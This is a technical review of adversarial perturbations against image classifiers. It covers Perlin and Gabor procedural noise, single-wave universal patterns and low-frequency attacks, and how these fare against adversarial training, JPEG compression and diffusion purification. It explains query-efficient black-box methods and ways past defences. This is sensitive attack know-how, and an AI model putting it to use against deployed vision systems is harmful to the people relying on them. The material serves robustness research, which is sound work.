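AutoZOOM's 13,525 queries can't be compared directly with QEBA's results. AutoZOOM has no fixed perturbation budget, and the SimBA paper lists its average $\ell_2$ norm as 26.74, compared with 9.53 for the pixel version of SimBA on a different network. QEBA uses only the predicted labels, and its tests measure how small the perturbation is after a given number of queries on a ResNet-18. Even for a single attack and network, the perturbation budget can matter more than the attack's design. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 0.05 to 4/255, Square Attack's average on the ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 652.

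## Why can one noise pattern fool a network on most images?

Square Attack's random starting stripes often fooled VGG16 on their own, although they do not depend on the image. A universal perturbation is one pattern that causes errors on many images, so an attacker can compute it once and reuse it without further queries.

In a linear classifier with weights $w$, adding $\delta$ to any image changes its score by $w\cdot\delta$, so one pattern can flip the label of every image whose score is close enough to the boundary for that change to carry it across. In a neural network the gradient differs between images, so a universal pattern works only if many of the gradients have something in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built universal perturbations in 2017 by running a white-box attack on one image after another and combining the results. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in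 *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, found that formulas from computer graphics produce patterns that look similar and have a similar effect, using four adjustable numbers and no access to the model.

### Perlin and Gabor noise

Graphics programmers use procedural noise to generate natural-looking textures. Perlin noise starts from a grid laid over the image, with an arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction at each grid point. To get the value $p$ at some position, one takes the four surrounding grid points, multiplies each arrow (as a dot product) by the displacement from its grid point, and blends the four results smoothly. This gives soft, cloud-like blobs. Co and colleagues add up several layers and pass the sum through a sine:

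$$G(x,y)=\sin\bigl(2\pi\phi\,S(x,y)\bigr),\qquad S(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega}p\!\left(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\right)$$

The wavelengths $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set the size of the grid cells in pixels. The number of octaves $\Omega$ is the number of layers, each twice as fine as the one before. The sine turns the clouds into bands, like contour lines on a map, and $\phi$ sets the spacing of the bands. With one layer and equal wavelengths $\lambda$, the bands near a grid point repeat $\phi/\lambda$ times per pixel. For $\lambda=60$ and $\phi=10$, that is 37 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Elsewhere the bands are wider or narrower, so one pattern covers a range of spatial frequencies.

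Gabor noise starts from a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$g=\exp\!\left(-\pi\sigma^2r^2\right)\,\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi u}{\lambda}\right),\qquad u=x\cos\omega+y\sin\omega$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the centre of the patch and $u$ is the position measured across the stripes. The stripes have wavelength $\lambda$ and direction $\omega$, and $\sigma$ controls the size of the patch. Co and colleagues call $\sigma$ the width, although in the formula as printed a larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller patch. The noise is the sum of copies of the patch at random positions. The fourth parameter, $\xi$, is the number of stripe directions in the mixture. A final step evens out the contrast so that the stripes are equally strong everywhere.

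### How many images does one pattern fool?

Co and colleagues drew 1,000 Perlin and 1,000 Gabor patterns with random parameters and added each one to the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. For comparison, they tested 10,000 patterns that randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by the full budget. The table gives the error rates of Inception v3, with the patterns of each kind ranked from weakest to strongest.

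| Pattern | Random noise | Gabor noise | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th percentile | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th percentile | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Strongest | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

These figures include the 22.3% of images that the network misclassified without any noise. Of the images it had classified correctly, the median Perlin pattern fooled it on at least 46% and the strongest on at least 66%. The corresponding figure for random noise is 6%.

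The strongest pattern also worked on four other networks. One of them, an Inception ResNet v2, had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples computed against other networks. The third column is calculated from the first two, and the last two columns show how often at least one pattern of a given kind caused an error.

| Network | Errors without noise | Errors with one Perlin pattern | Correct images fooled by it | Fooled by any Perlin pattern | Fooled by any random pattern |
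|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% | 86.7% | at least 81% | 98.3% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 77.4% | at least 70% | 96.3% | 55.7% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% | 73.2% | at least 66% | 93.6% | 46.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 20.1% | 58.2% | at least 48% | 87.0% | 38.7% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 20.1% | 45.9% | at least 32% | 79.4% | 37.5% |

The errors are spread unevenly over the images. In *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019) tested 1,000 Gabor patterns that changed each pixel value by at most 12 steps, and counted how many changed the prediction for each image. On Inception v3, a quarter of the images changed label under at most 0.3% of the patterns, and another quarter under at least 65.6%. The earlier study found the same split, and the images most sensitive to Perlin noise were largely those most sensitive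 to Gabor noise (correlations of 0.89 to 0.92). A universal pattern thus mainly fools the same group of sensitive images.

### Searching four numbers

Because the pattern has only four parameters, an attacker can search for a good one using very few queries. Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and then tries the parameters with the largest expected improvement.

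Tuning the Perlin parameters on 50 images produced a universal pattern with an error rate of 71.4% on 5,000 other images, and tuning on 500 images raised it to 72.9%. The search converged within 100 evaluations, or about 5,000 queries for 50 images. Tuning was only slightly better than guessing, though. The top 2% of random Perlin patterns had error rates above 70.2%, so an attacker who tried 50 at random would have had about a 64% chance of drawing at least one of them.

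They also searched for a separate pattern for each image, this time using the model's probabilities and only images that Inception v3 had classified correctly. The query counts are averages over the successful attacks:

| Attack | Query limit | Average queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
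| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Bandit attack with tiling | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit attack with tiling | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

Co and colleagues describe the reduction in queries as 100-fold, based on averages of 8.4 for the Perlin attack and 888 for the bandit attack. But the bandit average includes many hard images that the Perlin attack never solved, and these raise it because they take the most queries. When both attacks are limited to 1,000 queries, the bandit attack uses 27 times as many on average and succeeds less often.

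The low average makes sense because the median pattern already fools the network on almost half of the correctly classified images, so for many images the first or second guess is enough. But ten times as many queries raised the success rate by only 1.2 points, because more searching doesn't help if none of the patterns in this small family fools the network on an image.

### Thick bands or thin ones?

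The effect of frequency on the undefended networks depended on the type of noise. For Gabor noise, longer wavelengths went with higher error rates on all five networks. The correlation was at least 0.52 on each network and highest, at 0.90, on the adversarially trained one. For Perlin noise, a higher $\phi$, which gives thinner bands, went with higher error rates on the four undefended networks. The adversarially trained network was again more susceptible to thick bands. Co and colleagues suspect this is because its training had mostly covered high-frequency perturbations.

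They use "frequency" to mean how often edges follow one another in the pattern, and say explicitly that this is not the frequency of spectral analysis. The two can differ considerably. Stripes that jump between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ with 5 cycles per image have only 81% of their squared length at 5 cycles, and the rest lies at 15, 25 and higher odd multiples of 5. A thick-banded pattern with sharp edges therefore also contains fine detail. Conversely, if $\phi/\lambda$ exceeds half a cycle per pixel, the pixel grid can't represent the bands, and they appear as coarser ones.

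The correlations also depend on the range of parameters. Co and colleagues allowed Gabor wavelengths up to the full width of the image. If they drew them uniformly, about nine in ten patterns had fewer than ten cycles across the image. A correlation of 0.52 would then arise even if the tenth with the shortest wavelengths failed and all the others worked equally well. The later Gabor study used only wavelengths of 1.5 to 9 pixels, or about 25 cycles and more on a 224-pixel image. (Its formula treats $\lambda$ as a frequency, but a pixel grid cannot represent 1.5 cycles per pixel.) In that study, wavelength correlated weakly with the results on Inception v3 and apparently not at all on ResNet-50. The evidence supports the claim that adversarial training leaves a network most exposed to thick bands, but it does not show which Fourier frequencies make the best universal pattern.

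### A single wave

The simplest universal pattern with a known Fourier frequency is one wave. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions*, give a theoretical reason to try it. In a stack of convolutional layers without ReLUs or strides, and with filters that wrap around the edges, a wave that goes in comes out as a wave of the same frequency. Only its strength, phase and mix of channels change. Let the matrix $G_f$ describe this change at frequency $f$, and let $\delta_f$ be the perturbation's coefficients there, one per colour channel. The disturbance after the last layer then has squared length

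$$\sum_f\|G_f\,\delta_f\|^2$$

No term mixes two frequencies, so a perturbation of a given $\ell_2$ norm causes the largest disturbance when all of it is at the frequency where $G_f$ stretches most. Because the stack is linear, the disturbance is the same for every image. Normalisation layers and skip connections don't change the argument, but a layer with stride $s$ does, because aliasing mixes frequencies and the most sensitive direction can then combine up to $s^2$ waves. The theorem describes how much the internal values change and doesn't directly show whether the label changes.

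The attack needs only predicted labels, because the attacker just chooses a frequency along the width and one along the height. Tsuzuku and Sato took the frequency with the highest average effect on four ImageNet networks and used that same wave for all networks and images. They measured the share of changed predictions:

| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
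| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Single wave | 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Sign of the wave | 10/255 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Best 2017 universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Single wave | 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

Taking the sign of the wave turns it into hard-edged stripes that use the full budget at every pixel. At a budget of 10/255, this made the attack stronger on all four networks, most of all on GoogLeNet. The 2017 perturbations were still stronger, but computing them required a network's weights and a set of images.

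Yin and colleagues also tested stronger waves on ResNet-50. With the full norm in each colour channel, the waves that pushed its error rate above 70% peak at about 25/255, and those that pushed it above 90% peak at about 39/255. They describe these waves as single-query black-box attacks, although someone first has to find a good frequency.

On CIFAR-10, Tsuzuku and Sato chose the best wave separately for each of four convolutional networks. With a budget of 10/255, these waves changed 51% to 82% of predictions, while random noise changed 5% to 8%. On SVHN, with a budget of 30/255, the best wave changed 91% of a Wide ResNet's predictions but none of a VGG network's.

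### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tried two more formulas from graphics. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a grid of triangles, which removes the visible alignment with certain directions. Worley noise scatters points over the image and sets each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, which gives a pattern of cells.

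They tested Worley and simplex noise on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a budget of 0.0465, about 12/255. Worley noise with 100 points raised the error rate to 63.4% on Inception v3, 62.1% on VGG-19 and 61.6% on ResNet-50. Simplex noise raised it to 49% to 51% on Inception v3. These rates again include images misclassified without noise. Both kinds caused fewer errors (35% to 42%) on NASNet-style networks, which were designed by automatic search.

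The Simplex result is doubtful. In a second experiment by Yan and colleagues, which used a different implementation of Inception v3, Simplex noise caused an error rate of about 27%, compared with 49% in the first. Perlin noise caused 47% errors and Worley noise 68%. Worley noise was therefore more effective than the other two in both experiments, but Simplex noise beat Perlin noise in only one.

### Filters, textures or shared training data?

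Co and colleagues favour an explanation based on the first layers. Convolutional networks trained on photographs learn early filters that look like small Gabor patches and blobs of colour. A pattern of stripes would activate the same filters at every position, whatever the picture shows, and send a large false signal to later layers. White-box universal perturbations computed to disturb the early layers also look like procedural noise.

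Similar appearance is weak evidence, and neither study measured what happens inside the networks. Tsuzuku and Sato ran a better test by repeating the single-wave attack on a fully connected network with two hidden layers, which has no filters that slide over the image. On most datasets, the network was not especially sensitive to any frequency. They also found that the 2017 universal perturbations, which nobody had designed with frequency in mind, concentrate at the low and middle frequencies to which ImageNet networks are most sensitive. Both results fit an explanation based on convolution. However, the comparison between network types doesn't isolate the effect of convolution, because a fully connected network also learns different features from the same images.

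Texture is another possible explanation, because ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape. However, most patterns seem to disrupt recognition without imitating any particular class. If the noise worked by resembling an object's surface, most errors should go to one class with a matching texture. The strongest Gabor pattern did send 37.8% of the images it fooled to "window screen", the class that a ResNet-18 also recognised from a few frequencies alone. But for another Gabor pattern that was almost as strong, the most common label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of the images it fooled. For about 80% of Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label covered at most a tenth of the images.

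Co and colleagues also attacked YOLO v3, a network that locates and labels several objects in a picture. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its mean average precision, the standard score, mainly by making it miss objects such as people. They take this as evidence against the texture explanation, since the task involves locating objects. This is weak evidence, because a detector could still recognise objects by their texture.

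Shared training data would explain why a pattern that is strong on one of the five ImageNet networks is usually strong on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80. But the networks also share convolutional layers and training methods, and the experiments can't separate the effects of these factors. Universality itself doesn't require shared data. When Yan and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 alone, Simplex noise still caused errors on 39% of the test images for a ResNet-50 and 22% for a SENet. The data do seem to influence which patterns work, because Tsuzuku and Sato found different sensitive frequencies on different datasets.

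All of these experiments used convolutional networks, most of them designed before 2019. The theorem on strided layers gives some idea of what to expect from a vision transformer, whose first step is a convolution with a stride equal to the patch size. With 16-pixel patches on a 224-pixel image, the most sensitive direction of that step can combine up to 256 waves, with frequencies spaced 14 cycles per image apart along each axis. These waves can add up to almost any pattern that repeats from patch to patch, so a pattern fitted to the patch grid may disturb a transformer more than a single wave does. This prediction covers only the first layer, and the later attention layers are not linear.

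## Do low-frequency attacks get past adversarial training and denoising?

Low-frequency perturbations got past the best ImageNet defences of 2017, as well as defences that compress or simplify the image. But restricting an attack to low frequencies made it weaker against standard models and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Later defences use diffusion models to clean the image before classifying it. At least one low-frequency attack has defeated the basic form of this defence.

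### Four bands against defended models

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether low-frequency attacks work because they search fewer dimensions or because the frequencies are low. They restricted a gradient-based attack to four sets of DCT coefficients of equal size. For images 299 pixels wide, they used sets of 256², 128², 64² and 32² coefficients per channel. With 128² coefficients, or 18.3% of the total, their construction gives these limits:

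| Set | Frequencies it keeps |
|---|---|
| Low | Up to 63.5 cycles along each side |
| Middle | About 96 to 115 cycles along the faster-varying side |
| High | Above about 135 cycles along the faster-varying side |
| Random | About 29 rows and 29 columns of the DCT table, chosen at random |

The names of the sets are relative. The low set extends far above the 13.5-cycle maximum that Guo and colleagues keep at $r=1/8$, and the middle set lies in the upper half of the range. No set isolates the frequencies between 64 and 96 cycles.

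The standard model in these tests was NASNet-Large. The defended models came from a 2017 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The top four entries all processed the image before classifying it with an Inception ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training. The winner used a denoising network, and the other three used random resizing and padding, random geometric changes such as rotation and zoom, or a median filter. Sharma and colleagues put each of these four preprocessing steps in front of the same adversarially trained network. They ran the attacks on 1,000 images, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones.

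The low set beat the other three sets in every setting, so a smaller search space is not enough to explain the gain. Compared with an attack on the full spectrum, the results depended on the target:

| Target | Source of the perturbation | Low frequencies compared with the full spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | The same model | Worse |
| Adversarially trained model | The same model | Better with one gradient step and in targeted attacks, no better with ten untargeted steps |
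| The same model behind a processing step | The model without that step | Much better in all tests |
| Defended models | Other networks | Much better untargeted, but targeted attacks failed either way |
| Standard model | Other standard models | No better |

The low-frequency attack succeeded as often against the adversarially trained network with the winning denoiser as without it. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave the same pattern as the DCT restriction.

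Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defended models were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as standard ones. The low-frequency attack did about equally well on the standard and the adversarially trained model. It had a relative advantage on the adversarially trained model because the full-spectrum attack did much worse there. The similar vulnerability may partly reflect the large budget, since two models that both fail on nearly every image look equally vulnerable.

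A full-spectrum attack can choose a low-frequency perturbation, so at the same budget its best perturbation is at least as strong as the best low-frequency one. Restricting the attack to low frequencies can help only when the attacker's search falls short because it takes too few steps, ignores the defense's processing, or uses another model's gradient. Low frequencies helped mostly in such settings. The experiments thus show that low-frequency perturbations are easier to find and transfer better between defended models, but not that they are the strongest.

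### The opposite result on CIFAR-10

Sharma and colleagues repeated the test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with an error rate of 12.9% on ordinary images, using a ten-step attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The table gives the success rates for low-frequency sets of different widths.

| Source of the perturbation | 4 coefficients per side | 8 per side | 16 per side | 24 per side | All 32 (full spectrum) |
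|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 26.5% | 37.0% | 46.4% | 48.1% | 54.6% |
| Another adversarially trained model | 20.0% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 33.1% | 38.1% |
| A standard model | 14.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 14.4% |

Narrowing the band reduced the success rate, even for perturbations from another adversarially trained model, the case in which low frequencies had helped on ImageNet. Perturbations from a standard model did almost nothing at any width, since a success rate of 14.4% is barely above the ordinary error rate. The narrowest band contains only 1/64 of the coefficients but added about 14 points to the error rate, a third of what the full spectrum added.

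Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to image size, arguing that a 32×32 image has too few frequencies for the restriction to matter. This is plausible, because the narrowest low-frequency set in the ImageNet tests has 32 DCT coefficients per side and reaches 15.5 cycles per image. That is the whole DCT range of a CIFAR-10 image.

But the two models also differed in their training. The CIFAR-10 model had trained on multi-step perturbations computed against itself, using the same kind of attack as the test. The ImageNet model had trained partly on perturbations computed against other networks. Stronger training may have left the CIFAR-10 model with fewer weaknesses at low frequencies, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of image size.

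### JPEG compression and coarser colours

Guo and colleagues tested two defences that process the image and need no training: JPEG compression at quality 75, and rounding each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. They ran the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network still classified correctly after processing.

The full-spectrum attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency attack, using no information about which defence was in place, reduced the average mean squared change to about 0.001 by 30,000 queries. That value is the largest change the researchers counted as a success, so an average near it means the attack succeeded on many images but not all. The defences also slowed the low-frequency attack considerably. On the undefended network, it needed fewer than 3,000 queries to reach the average that the full-spectrum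 attack reached after 30,000.

JPEG affects the two kinds of perturbation differently, as a calculation for a grey image shows. A mean squared change of 0.001 typically moves a pixel by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If the change is independent noise at each pixel, it also typically moves each coefficient of an 8×8 block by about 8. With the standard brightness table at quality 75, JPEG rounds the coefficient for the finest pattern in a block to a multiple of 50. That coefficient is usually close to zero in a photograph, so it rounds to zero with or without the noise.

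If the same change lies entirely below 14 cycles on a 224-pixel image, about 60% of its squared length falls on the average brightness of JPEG's blocks. The coefficient that stores each block's average shifts by about 50. JPEG rounds this coefficient to multiples of 8, so nearly all of the change survives.

For an ideal low-pass filter $P$, the result is exact. The filter is linear, so

$$P(x+\delta)=P(x)+P(\delta)=P(x)+\delta$$

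whenever every frequency in $\delta$ lies in the band that the filter keeps. To remove the perturbation, the filter would have to remove the band that holds most of the photograph's power.

An attacker who knows about the filter loses only the gradient energy outside the band the filter keeps. By the earlier estimate for a ResNet-50, a filter that kept only the block at $r=1/8$ would make the shortest successful perturbation about 1.6 times as long, but it would also discard 63 of every 64 image coefficients.

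Rounding colours to 3 bits is harder to explain this way, because it treats each pixel separately rather than filtering frequencies. A smooth change may survive because it pushes many neighbouring pixels over the same rounding threshold, leaving a patch of shifted colour, whereas pixel noise pushes scattered pixels in different directions. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Later adversarial training

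Later adversarially trained models usually face stronger tests than the models of 2017 did. AutoAttack, for example, includes Square Attack, which searches with blocks of uniform colour. A model that withstands every perturbation of up to 8/255 also withstands the low-frequency ones. However, no attack is certain to find the strongest perturbation, so passing these tests suggests that a model resists low-frequency attacks of that size but does not guarantee it.

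Two earlier results are less reassuring. Huang and colleagues found that the low-frequency part of a perturbation did nearly all of the damage to robust CIFAR models. Liu and colleagues' label-only attacks on an adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 did much better when they started from a uniform colour change than from pixel noise, so smooth patterns are still a better starting point against a robust model, at least with 500 queries.

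Nie and colleagues tested FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP, on general object datasets with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Its accuracy fell only from 66.6% to 65.4% under AutoAttack. Such a small drop suggests that they computed the perturbations against the original CLIP. If so, the test measures transfer, and it gives little information about low-frequency attacks because perturbations against CLIP lie mainly at mid-to-high frequencies.

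### Training against perturbations in one band

If adversarial training leaves a model vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations, one could train on them. Sharma and colleagues do not determine whether robustness to these perturbations is inherently hard to achieve or whether training generates too few of them.

The two-band classifier from earlier sections suggests a further difficulty. If training uses worst-case perturbations in only one band, the best weight in that band becomes $\Delta/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ grows with the budget, and the weight in the other band stays at $\Delta/\sigma^2$. In the table, the training budget is 49% of the change in the trained band that originally flipped an average image.

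| Training | Low-band change that flips an average image | High-band change that flips an average image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.05 |
| Against high-band perturbations | 0.51 | 1.05 |
| Against low-band perturbations | 21 | 0.026 |

The band used in training becomes 21 times as hard to attack, while the other becomes about twice as easy. This happens because the classifier stops using the first band, so its score depends entirely on the second. Training against high-frequency perturbations alone would therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to low-frequency ones, the kind of weakness that Sharma and colleagues found. The example is simple, and a network with many useful features in each band might not abandon one entirely.

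Few experiments have tested this idea. Yin and colleagues found that training with low-frequency noise did not protect a CIFAR-10 model against fog, but that noise was random, not adversarial. Bernhard and colleagues added their penalties on filtered images to adversarial training, treating the removal of a frequency band as a further perturbation. On SVHN, adversarial training alone gave 93% accuracy on clean images and 54% under projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. Adding penalties for both low-pass and high-pass versions raised accuracy under attack to 66% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. With only the low-pass penalty, accuracy under attack reached at most 61%, with 90% on clean images.

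This supports covering several bands at once. However, the test attack could use the full spectrum, so the results don't show how well the models resist an attack concentrated on one band.

### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in small steps. Diffusion purification uses it as a defence. The defender mixes noise into the incoming image, lets the model remove it, and then classifies the result:

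$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random pixel noise, and $\alpha$ falls as the defender adds more of it. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoising model should then restore the image. The defender doesn't need to know the attack or change the classifier.

How much of a perturbation survives depends on its frequency. Suppose that the denoiser is linear and treats each frequency separately. The most accurate one multiplies the coefficient at frequency $f$ by

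$$\frac{p_f}{p_f+s^2}$$

where $p_f$ is the power of photographs at that frequency and $s^2$ is the noise variance after rescaling. The denoiser multiplies any perturbation at that frequency by the same factor. On ImageNet, a common noise level with the usual schedule gives $s\approx0.26$ on a scale from 0 to 1, about 17 times a perturbation of 4/255. For a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and whose power falls as $1/f^2$, about 95% of a perturbation at 10 cycles survives. Half survives at 45 cycles, and about 17% at 100 cycles.

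Real diffusion models are nonlinear and capture far more about images than their power spectrum. Still, the estimate explains why smooth perturbations should be harder for a purifier to remove than fine ones. Smooth perturbations resemble the ordinary variation in light and colour in photographs, so they stand out less.

Observations of real purifiers are partly consistent with this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely restores the clean image and more often smooths the perturbation into regions that change in one consistent direction.

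### Does the noise or the denoising protect the classifier?

The original purification method, DiffPure, had 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Later evaluations lowered such figures. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) explain in *TARO* that a purifier can seem far more robust than it is if the attack doesn't compute gradients through the whole purification process, or doesn't account for its random noise.

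These gradients take a lot of computation, so attackers may use a shortcut called BPDA. They run the purifier normally but compute the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this works against JPEG and blur filters, which change a clean image very little. It works much less well against diffusion models, which alter even clean images in structured ways. A diffusion purifier may therefore withstand BPDA because it is hard to differentiate, not because it is robust.

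*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the role of the noise by giving the attacker access to the random draws. It found that the purifiers depend on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and have little ability to remove the perturbation itself. The paper also found that training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations improved its robustness. This training brings purification closer to adversarial training and probably makes it depend more on which perturbations the training includes.

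The frequency results depend on whether the attack takes the purifier into account. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, attacked ImageNet classifiers by changing pixels, Fourier magnitudes or phases. The perturbations were mainly high-frequency against a ResNet-50 and mainly middle- and low-frequency against the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. Purification with a diffusion model helped against all the attacks, and helped the transformers more than the ResNet.

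They report that accuracy under attack improved by up to 772% relative to the undefended ResNet, a figure that is large partly because the undefended accuracy was low. Purifying clean images lowered accuracy by 8.6% for the ResNet, 5.6% for ViT-B and 6.8% for Swin-B. The attack's loss included the classifier but not the purifier, and it penalised large changes heavily, so the perturbations were probably just large enough to cross a decision boundary. A purifier can undo the effect of such a perturbation without removing it, because even a random shift may move the image back across the boundary.

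DiffBreak, a 2025 evaluation of purifiers, used low-frequency perturbations and a measure of visual similarity to guide the attack. Wesego and Rooshenas report that it made standard diffusion purification collapse. This is the clearest evidence that low frequencies remain a weakness of purifiers. But if the similarity measure allowed larger pixel changes than a small $\ell_\infty$ budget does, those larger changes would account for some of the damage.

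Wesego and Rooshenas favour purifiers that adjust the image directly until it is likely under the diffusion model, which were more resilient in earlier tests. Their version, TARO, denoises the image at a high and a low noise level. The high level suppresses more of the perturbation but loses more detail, so TARO starts from that result and adds back a scaled difference between the two. It improved accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but $\ell_2$ perturbations were harder to correct. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute this to smoother, more widely spread distortions, which fits the estimate above.

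### Defences that assume high-frequency perturbations

Several recent purification methods preserve the low frequencies of the attacked image to keep its content. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) found that perturbations damage an image's amplitudes and phases more as frequency rises. Its method therefore copies the attacked image's low-frequency amplitudes into the result at every denoising step and keeps the phases close to those of the attacked image, especially at low frequencies. *MANI-Pure* (2025) does the same and also concentrates the added noise in the frequency bands it treats as vulnerable.

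This design leaves low-frequency changes in amplitude unaltered. By the linear estimate, the extra risk may be small, since an ordinary purifier already lets most of such a change through. The larger problem is that the evidence for the assumption doesn't show that the classifier is safe at low frequencies. As in the wavelet comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the damage there looks small because the image content is so large.

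Nie and colleagues built a defence for CLIP on a similar assumption and tested its limits. The defence compares CLIP's vector for an image with its vector for a low-pass copy. If the two are similar, it leaves the image alone. Otherwise, it adjusts the image to move its vector towards the low-pass copy's vector and away from the original one.

Across 16 datasets, average accuracy with the defence was 58.1% under projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, and 62.9% on clean images. Simply classifying a low-pass version of each image gave 34.5%. On four datasets, accuracy was higher under attack than without it, which would be very unlikely if the attack had been designed to account for the defence. Nie and colleagues suggest that the perturbation contains information about where the decision boundary lies, which helps the correction.

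They then attacked with changes that don't fit the assumption. A 32×32 pixel patch in a corner of the image left accuracy at 57.3%, because the low-pass filter suppressed most of the patch's effect. Smooth adjustments to the colour curves of the whole image reduced accuracy to 3.7%, against 2.2% with no defence. The colour changes survive the low-pass filter, so they also appear in the reference copy. If both versions give the same wrong answer, the comparison may not detect the attack. These colour changes were not held to a small $\ell_\infty$ limit, and Nie and colleagues had found that CLIP withstands low-frequency perturbations better than high-frequency ones at small budgets. A smooth attack on CLIP can therefore get past the filter, but it requires a larger change to the image.

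## Which perturbations can people see?

Whether someone notices a perturbation depends on its spatial frequency, how large the picture appears and what the picture shows. The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms don't account for any of these. At ordinary viewing distances, a wavy pattern with 10 to 30 cycles per image should be easier to see than pixel noise of the same norm. There is little direct evidence for this, because the controlled studies with human viewers tested other kinds of change.

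### The contrast sensitivity curve

The contrast of a wave is the difference between its lightest and darkest luminance, divided by their sum. People can see the wave only if its contrast exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many cycles fit into one degree of visual angle (about 1 cm seen from 57 cm away). The contrast sensitivity function plots 1 divided by this threshold against cycles per degree. *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns. According to *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity*, the function looks roughly like an upside-down U, and researchers usually measure it at 5 to 10 frequencies.

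In *Population receptive field (pRF) measurements of chromatic responses in human visual cortex*, five people were most sensitive to light-dark patterns at 2 cycles per degree, and to colour patterns at the lowest frequencies. Sensitivity was also lower 8 degrees from the centre of gaze than 2 degrees from it. *Internal noise sources limiting contrast sensitivity* found that sensitivity peaked at intermediate frequencies only at high brightness. In dim light, it fell as frequency rose.

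A wave with an amplitude of 16/255 on a plain mid-grey background has a contrast of about 27% on a typical monitor, whose light output is roughly proportional to the pixel value raised to the power 2.2. At 1/255, the contrast is about 1.7%. People with normal sight can typically detect contrasts below 1% at the spatial frequencies they see best, so even the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store may be visible on plain grey. Waves with much higher contrast can go unnoticed in photographs.

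### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

An image of width $w$ seen from a distance $D$ fills an angle of

$$\theta = 2\arctan\!\left(\frac{w}{2D}\right)$$

and a pattern with $f$ cycles per image has about $f/\theta$ cycles per degree. If a 224-pixel image fills 10 degrees, DCT index 28, the edge of the block at $r=1/8$, is at 14 cycles per image or 1.4 cycles per degree. The highest frequency along a side, 112 cycles per image, is at 11.2 cycles per degree.

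The experiment in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) used images 15.24 cm wide, viewed from 61 cm, so each spanned 14.2 degrees of visual angle. The table shows how the same image looks from other distances.

| Distance | Angle | 14 cycles per image | 112 cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 cm | 28° | 0.5 per degree | 4.0 per degree |
| 61 cm | 14.2° | 1.0 per degree | 7.9 per degree |
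| 87 cm | 10° | 1.4 per degree | 11.2 per degree |
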